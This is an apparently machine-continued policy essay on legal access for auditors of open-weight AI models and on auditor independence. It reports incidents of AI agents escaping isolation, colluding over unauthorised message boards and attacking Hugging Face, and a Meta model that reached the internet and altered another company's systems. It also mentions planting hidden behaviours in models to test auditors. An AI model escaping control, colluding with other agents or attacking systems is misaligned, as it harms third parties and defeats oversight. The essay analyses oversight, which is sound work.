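Developers could make all of these checks more reliable by publishing a hash of the complete training data on the day they release the weights. If they build it from a tree of smaller hashes, an auditor who sees only a sample can confirm that it belongs to the same dataset. Hashing takes very little computation compared with training, reveals almost nothing about the data, and would make it much harder to remove embarrassing files unnoticed before an audit a year later.

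## What does the law entitle auditors to see?

Secure ways of showing auditors confidential material are of little use if a developer can simply refuse to show it. Whether it can refuse depends on the law, which may create any of four things:

- **A duty to test:** the developer must evaluate its model, but its own staff can do the work.
- **A duty to publish:** the developer must disclose certain information, usually in a form it writes itself.
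- **A regulator's power to obtain access:** a government body can demand documents or examine the model.
- **A duty to admit independent auditors:** the developer must let outsiders check its work, whether or not a regulator has asked any questions.

Lawmakers have mostly created duties to test and publish. Of the jurisdictions in the table, only Illinois has created a general duty to admit independent auditors, which starts in 2028.

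| Jurisdiction | Duty to test | Duty to publish | Regulator's access | Duty to admit auditors | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | For models with systemic risk | Summary of training content | Documents, weights, source code and more | None in the Act; a voluntary code calls for external evaluation | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| US federal government | None | None | Early access under a voluntary framework | None | Reportedly excluded |
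| California | Large developers assess catastrophic risk by their own rules | Safety framework and transparency reports | Risk summaries and incident reports | None | Same as closed models |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with power to add reporting rules | None | Same as closed models; university research exempt |
| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | Annual audit of large developers | Same as closed models |
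| China | For public services that can influence opinion | Limited | Explanations of training data and algorithms | None | Depends mainly on whether someone offers the model as a public service |

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and their developers "providers". The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the rules as they stood on 27 July 2026. They give every provider four duties:

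1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

A provider of an open-source model is exempt from the two documentation duties but still needs the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code.

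The exemption fits poorly with what auditors need, because it covers the document in which a developer would explain to a regulator how it trained the model. The exemption would make more sense if it applied only to fully open models, whose developers have already published most of that information.

Many open-weight models may not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence is not open source if it bans commercial use or imposes extra conditions on companies with many users. The licences of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 put conditions on large commercial users, so it is doubtful that they count as open source. If they don't, their developers would owe the same documentation as developers of closed models.

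The training summary requirement applies to every developer, but a summary reveals much less than the dataset itself. Under the Commission's 2025 template, developers list the main datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and name the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies list the top 10% of domains, and small ones list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. An auditor could learn from this that the developer had scraped a website that hosts a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark's questions remained in the training data after filtering.

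Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The package left the wording of the open-source exemption unchanged.

### Open models with systemic risk

A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

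Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model, including with adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article doesn't require an outside tester, so a provider could comply using its own staff.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but leaves much of the detail to judgement. Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate access" with their three access levels.

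Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists publishing the weights for download as one acceptable way to provide this access. An open-weight developer therefore meets much of this commitment on release day without doing anything specifically for auditors, but publishing the weights does not give outsiders the training data or a helpful-only variant.

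Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta, then one of the most important open-weight developers, declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still show the Commission, by other adequate means, that it complies with the Act. The Code therefore gives regulators a standard to compare companies against, but an auditor cannot invoke it when a non-signatory refuses access.

### What the European Commission can demand

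The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can start by requesting the documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The power to request other information matters for exempt open models, whose developers may never have written the standard documentation.

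If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so only to assess whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act provides no other way to bring outside auditors into a company, and these experts act on the Commission's behalf. A university group that suspects a problem can send a complaint but cannot demand access to anything.

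Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the European Commission can demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The demand can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees" and beyond. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which solves part of the confidentiality problem in voluntary audits.

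The regulation's examples of what the Commission can access do not include training data. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission could argue that it needs the data to assess compliance, but a provider might reply that a dataset is not part of the model. Access to the weights alone would be a large gain for a closed model, but the Commission can already download an open model's weights. For open models, the most important question about this power is therefore whether it covers training data, and the regulation does not clearly answer it.

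The Commission may be limited more by staffing than by legal authority. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even with outside experts, a unit of that size could examine only a few models in depth each year.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them. Some requests concerned safety, while others focused on copyright and transparency, especially those sent to companies that had not published a training summary or joined earlier voluntary talks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, says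 that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties.

In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, adds that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it was not satisfied with the documents they had volunteered about their escaped agents. Those cases involve closed models, but they suggest the office will not always accept a company's own account.

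The Commission could also go further and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to a spokesman quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. For an open model, such an order could stop the developer from distributing the weights in the EU but would not affect existing copies.

#### Can the Commission act before release?

Because a recall works so badly for open weights, it matters a great deal whether the Commission can examine a model before its weights are public. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because the testing and documentation duties may not apply to a model still in the laboratory.

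Other parts of the rules, however, suggest that oversight can begin before a model is released. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen during training. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Under the July regulation, the Commission can take urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the rules.

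It could therefore probably block a release in an emergency, but it has no routine right to approve open models in advance. The rules also do not require a provider to wait while the AI Office reads its notification, so the weights could be public before an evaluation begins.

### The voluntary federal review in the United States

Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to examine foundation models. An executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two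 most advanced models.

MacCarthy likewise considers the framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses could face export controls or some other intervention. But the framework apparently does not cover open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. The administration has published so little about it that this exclusion is hard to confirm, and outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusion depends on a model's licence, its origin or the company's plans.

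MacCarthy traces the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials who had suggested that the government might restrict Chinese open models over claims that their developers had copied American ones. MacCarthy thinks they were right to oppose a ban but went too far, because a model can stay legal and still undergo a safety review.

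The federal government was more cautious in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being because there was too little evidence to justify doing so. It also wanted the government to keep collecting evidence on the risks, including through audits, and to be ready to act. The advice to keep collecting evidence still applies, but the NTIA's judgement that restrictions were premature is of little use for judging today's models because it predates DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.

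### Three state laws and one duty to audit

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

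None of the three laws exempts open models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the oldest. Under that law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which clearly covers publishing weights. Giving someone a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can give auditors the weights without triggering the duties that come with a release.

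SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties in those assessments. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer whose outside evaluators did very little can comply by saying so. The report may appear at the same time as the weights, too late for readers to object before the release.

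The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people could already find in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss its model's advice on weapons because a rival's open model gives the same advice. This is unusually helpful for open models because it avoids, at least in this part of the definition, the moving baseline that makes marginal risk hard to control.

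According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also lets a new state office consider further reporting and publication rules, so New York could ask for more information without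 passing another law.

#### The Illinois audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law of its kind to require independent audits. Large frontier developers must commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

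The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. It does not list weights, training data or internal test results, so each audit may begin with an argument about what is necessary. The developer can also require auditors to read documents on its premises, and can forbid copying or restrict their notes.

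Auditors assess whether the company complies with the law's transparency section, including its duty to follow its own framework, and this limits what they can justify asking for. If an open-weight developer promises in its framework to test models with adversarial fine-tuning before each release, the auditors could reasonably ask for the records of those tests and the model version used. If the developer makes no such promise, the auditors can criticise its absence but would have a weaker claim to see such evidence or run the tests themselves.

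The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it and send the same version to the state. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The report must describe the information the auditors reviewed, so readers should at least learn whether they looked at a model or only at paperwork. But an annual audit could take place many months after the weights were released, so it is more useful for judging the company's procedures than for deciding on a particular release.

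### A large company and a small laboratory

Two invented developers show how the thresholds work. Both publish their weights under a licence that meets the EU's definition. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing used in training from the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*:

Training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

| | Large company | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $20 million |
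| Parameters | 500 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| EU duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, testing and incident reports | Copyright policy and training summary |
| California and New York | Framework, transparency reports, risk summaries and incident reports | None |
| Illinois | The same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | None |

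The laboratory's model still counts as general-purpose in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines set an indicative minimum of 10²³ operations. The Commission could ask the laboratory for information or evaluate the model to check compliance. It could not evaluate the model on the other ground, to investigate systemic risk, because the model is far below the systemic-risk threshold.

The harder cases lie between these two. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, so a new open model trained at the same scale would presumably be subject to the full EU duties but to none of the three states' duties. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only that share counts in the formula. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters that used 50 billion per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which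 is just above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

The revenue threshold creates another gap. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train the same model as the large company and still not be a large frontier developer. It would not need a safety framework or an audit. It would still have to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in the New York and Illinois laws for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. Revenue is an especially poor guide to an open model's reach, because millions of people may download a model that earns its developer little.

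Someone who fine-tunes the large company's model would rarely take on the company's legal duties. The European Commission says that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and its guidelines suggest a threshold: the modification must use more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. The state laws focus on the computing power the developer used, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably not qualify there either. This spares thousands of hobbyists unnecessary paperwork, but it also means there may be no one responsible for testing a specialist derivative that is much more dangerous than the original model.

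### China's rules for models and services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023), apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering such a service are exempt. On a natural reading, publishing weights therefore doesn't bring a developer under the rules, but offering the public a chatbot that runs on those weights does. Large open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI are covered because they also run public services.

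In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and provide technical support. As written, these rules give Chinese regulators clearer access to information about training data than the EU's July regulation gives its regulators. They don't give that access to independent researchers or to foreign users of a Chinese open model.

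TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, required service providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. At least 96% of those items had to be acceptable. Providers could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside body. They also had to build on a foundation model that had been filed with the authorities, which made it hard to base a public service on a foreign open model. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

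These tests put great weight on political and other prohibited content, so passing them is not strong evidence about biological or cyber risks. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which is guidance, not law, discusses the danger that flaws in open models spread to products built on them. But China has no general requirement to test what someone could do with published weights after fine-tuning them.

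### Documents from a developer abroad

Regulators often have an open model on their own servers while its training records are in another country. Most laws are written to cover the developer anyway. According to a European Commission Q&A, the AI Act applies to providers outside the EU and to models they supply for free. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible in those states, which would include every major frontier developer worldwide.

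A regulator can claim authority over a foreign developer much more easily than it can get the developer's documents. The EU tries to solve this by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. So the regulator may have no local contact for a small foreign developer of such a model, and no standard documentation to ask for.

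A representative is also only useful if the developer cooperates, which the law of the developer's home country may forbid. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office demanded training records from a Chinese company, the company might have to break either Chinese or EU law, or wait for approval and never get it.

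Legal threats work best against a company that has something to lose. A developer with paying customers in Europe may hand over documents to protect that business, but one that only uploads weights to a public site can ignore a fine because it will never have to pay it. Regulators could then turn to hosting sites and cloud companies within their reach, which might restrict the supply of the model but wouldn't get auditors the training data, because those companies don't have it.

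MacCarthy proposes requiring all models to comply with US safety rules to enter the American market, and cooperating with China on narrow technical risks. The market requirement would probably influence the large Chinese developers. An agreement between the two governments could achieve more, such as by letting an institute in each country inspect domestic training records and share its conclusions. The two countries already work together against online scams and child abuse networks, though inspecting a leading company's trade secrets is far more sensitive.

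Until something like this exists, a regulator can test the weights itself, as CAISI has done with several Chinese models. It can also report which questions it could not answer without the developer's help, so that public agencies and companies do not mistake a good test result for a complete audit.

### Should open models be exempt?

Cost is the main reason to exempt open models. Many come from universities, non-profits and small companies that give their work away and have no revenue to pay for lawyers or auditors. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many products. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but warned that these companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

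Supporters also argue that open models already receive public scrutiny. Anyone can test them, and government institutes, universities and rival companies do. If a developer understates a danger, outsiders can catch it without any legal right of access. This argument is strong for questions about what a model does, and even stronger for fully open models.

Strict rules could also reduce competition by leaving only the largest developers able to publish weights, whereas open models now let companies adapt AI to their needs without depending on a few suppliers. Some developers would keep their models closed, and independent researchers would lose the access they now have. A badly designed audit rule could therefore reduce outside scrutiny overall.

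MacCarthy's case against an exemption for open models starts with how models behave in ordinary use. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange if releasing the weights excused the new model from checks that the old one needed, since a model's tendency to misbehave does not depend on how the company distributes it.

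The fact that users can remove an open model's safeguards doesn't justify exempting open models, because tampering evaluations can test a model with its safeguards removed. Public scrutiny doesn't justify an exemption either, because it starts too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

Neither the cost argument, which depends on a developer's size, nor the scrutiny argument, which depends on how much information it publishes, supports an exemption for a large company that publishes its weights and keeps everything else secret. Size thresholds, like those in the state laws, protect a small laboratory whether its model is open or closed, but the law should also include a capability test to cover powerful models from companies with low revenue. A developer that publishes its data, code and test results could reasonably be excused from documenting the same things for a regulator.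 One that publishes only the weights should still have to provide that documentation, because no outsider can reconstruct it.

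## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

Auditors' right of access is useful only if they are free to report what they find. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and each developer will hire its own auditor. An auditor with the weights, the training data and on-site access can still produce a misleading report if the developer chooses the questions, sets the deadline and edits the text.

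### How the terms of an audit can bias it

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the current market for AI evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the real risk.

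Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each auditor has a 20% chance of missing. If a neutral body assigns one auditor, the chance of a clean report is 20%. If the developer can privately hire five and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

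Paying auditors a fee that doesn't depend on their findings removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want the client to renew its contract. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that limit because so few companies build frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, because an auditor who hopes to sell a fix has a financial interest in how it describes the problem.

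The developer may also decide whether an audit happens at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a low mark for promising outside tests of its safeguards only when it thinks a release warrants them. After the tests, the developer may control what the public reads about them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

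### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents shows how these pressures work when everyone appears to be acting in good faith. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages in July 2026. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did and why.

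OpenAI had requested one of the seven questions agreed in advance, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The company also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigation also excluded the company's safeguards, its planned repairs and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Even perfect answers to the seven questions would therefore not have shown whether a similar incident was likely to happen again.

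The original plan allowed only two days on site. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site. METR says the extra data greatly strengthened the report. If OpenAI had kept to the original schedule, the report would have relied on a small sample chosen by the company under investigation.

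METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out.

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Although that may have been a sensible precaution, it meant the investigators could study records of the agents' behaviour but not reproduce it.

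OpenAI could redact the report, but not the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how the prototype was trained. The published report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. This statement is a useful safeguard because readers at least know whether the investigators objected.

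An auditor that depends on voluntary access has a reason to be tactful with a company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR says it worried that a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

The case involved an unreleased model at a mainly closed developer, so not all of its lessons apply to open models. If the model had been open-weight and public, the investigators could have run it themselves and chosen another model to help with the analysis. But they would still have needed the developer's logs, staff and unreleased checkpoints. An open-weight developer can also restrict the dates, select the records and redact the report, as OpenAI could.

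### Four approaches to independence

Several recent proposals are meant to reduce developers' control over their auditors. They address different parts of the problem, and some could work together.

| Approach | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who accredits auditors? | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier AI Auditing" (Brundage and colleagues) | Usually the company, under standard terms that discourage shopping around | Usually the company for now, with a move towards less direct payment | An accreditation programme, with a non-profit body to oversee auditors | The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, see all of it; the public sees a summary or redacted version |
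| AEF-1 | Compatible with different methods of selection | Compatible with different funders, if pay does not depend on the results | A standard for evaluations, which an accreditor could apply | The evaluator controls how the results are presented |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies, through opt-in fees | The clearinghouse system, under federal oversight | Depends on the clearinghouse's rules |
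| Embedded auditors | The company, under current voluntary arrangements | Varies; METR's policy is to refuse fees | No established accreditor | The evaluator and company see confidential evidence; METR is to publish its results |

#### Assurance levels

"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models. This makes them hard to apply to open models, because publishing the weights provides much of the access needed for the higher levels but little of the information needed even for the lower ones.

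| Level | Typical duration | Typical access | What published weights provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Full access to the released version only |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of training records and data, and staff interviews | The model access for the released version, but not the records or interviews |
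| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | White-box access to one of those models |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decisions, to detect deliberate deception | Very little |

A university group that fine-tunes a downloaded model has not carried out an AAL-3 audit, even though it has white-box access. Its results may be excellent evidence about that model but reveal little about the developer's training data or other models. For open models, separate ratings for evidence about the released weights and evidence about the company would be clearer.

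The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It describes the top two levels as unachievable for now. Because the levels do not themselves make auditors independent, the paper also recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company and that people who move between auditors and developers observe a cooling-off period. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count this against it.

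#### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Evaluators must at least be able to make open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. Kalkar and colleagues add that people must not take part in an evaluation if they or an immediate family member own shares in the company being evaluated.

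These conditions are useful because a reader can check each one. The Hugging Face investigation had plenty of computing power but would probably have failed the conditions on queries to the model and control over the scope. The standard is less useful against a developer who refuses an evaluation altogether.

The developer of an open-weight model can meet the minimum condition on model access by releasing the model, so computing power is a bigger obstacle than access.

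#### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each job. A company could no longer choose a lenient auditor over a strict one, and the auditor would not depend on that company for its next contract.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan because companies can stay out if they expect a bad result or leave after getting one. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law, with a sliding scale of fees, and would have one body accredit auditors and a separate one handle the money and assign the work. A company that disagreed with an auditor over access could take the dispute to an arbitrator instead of refusing.

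They also propose different versions of each report. The company and the oversight body would get the full findings, as would regulators and courts when a case required action. The public would get a statement of what the audit covered, its overall result and its limits. Auditors could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding records.

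A federal clearinghouse could make poor assignments while there are few qualified auditors, and a mistake in its rules would affect every audit. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, but such influence could also affect a clearinghouse under federal oversight. Giving its board fixed terms, publishing the reasons for each assignment, and letting other funders commission audits outside the system would help.

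#### Auditors inside the company

Embedded auditors work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such a team and compared it to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic.

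OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

The best argument for embedding is that some failures happen long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point is sound. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also by Apollo, warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence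 on decisions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed such ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. An embedded team can still find things that outsiders would not see, but the public should treat it as a source of evidence and not as a regulator.

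The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, tries to limit these conflicts. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. By this standard, a large consulting firm would have to show what else it sells to the developer it evaluates.

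Embedded auditors at an open-weight developer should spend most of their time on what the company will not publish, such as training data, earlier checkpoints and the discussions that lead to a release. Outsiders can test the final weights after release, but they cannot observe how the company responded to a worrying result in the weeks before it.

### Who checks the auditors?

Accreditation is at an early stage. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn state recognition as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't require developers to use these verifiers. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would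 inspect AI auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

Documents and interviews are a weak test of whether someone can find a hidden flaw. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the kind of proficiency tests used for forensic laboratories, in which some routine cases are secretly exercises with known answers. Modified open models are well suited to this. An accreditor could plant a harmful behaviour in six of ten models and ask applicants to find the planted behaviours without raising false alarms about the four unchanged models. As with the auditing games described earlier, success on planted flaws would not guarantee success on natural ones, but repeated failure would be a good reason to refuse accreditation.

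Open weights also let others check an auditor's work. If an auditor reports that a model refuses nearly all requests to help with cyberattacks, a university or a rival company can run the same test. An auditor who gave a dangerous model a favourable report would risk public embarrassment within days of release. Auditors of closed models face less of this pressure, because outsiders may be unable to get the same version or remove its filters.

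This check conflicts with keeping test questions secret. The auditor could publish some of the questions and give the rest to a second accredited auditor, who can repeat the full test and keep those questions secret. Claims about confidential training data need a similar arrangement, since the public can't repeat that part of the audit.

Repeat tests also need funding. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their proposed fund for replication, incident investigations and retesting. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original auditors could veto this work. The money should pay for more work when the model is open, because a second auditor can often start without negotiating access.

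### Who pays when the developer cannot?

Many open developers could not afford a thorough audit. In six days, METR used credits worth about 2% of the annual revenue of the small laboratory in the earlier legal example, not counting staff time.

There may be no one willing to pay for an audit of a derivative. The original developer didn't make it, the person who uploaded it may be anonymous, and the hosting site may earn nothing from it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses an auditor tested, so a good result for the original model would not automatically apply to a derivative.

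#### Public funding

Governments can choose which models to test based on risk, without waiting for anyone to hire an auditor. CAISI and UK AISI already do this. NIST has also started a programme of independent evaluations on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Public money brings political pressure, as the reported order to pause CAISI's publications suggests. Mixed funding could reduce that pressure. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Separate committees evaluate its projects independently of both sponsors. A similar institute for AI could keep operating, at least for a while, if either government or industry cut its funding.

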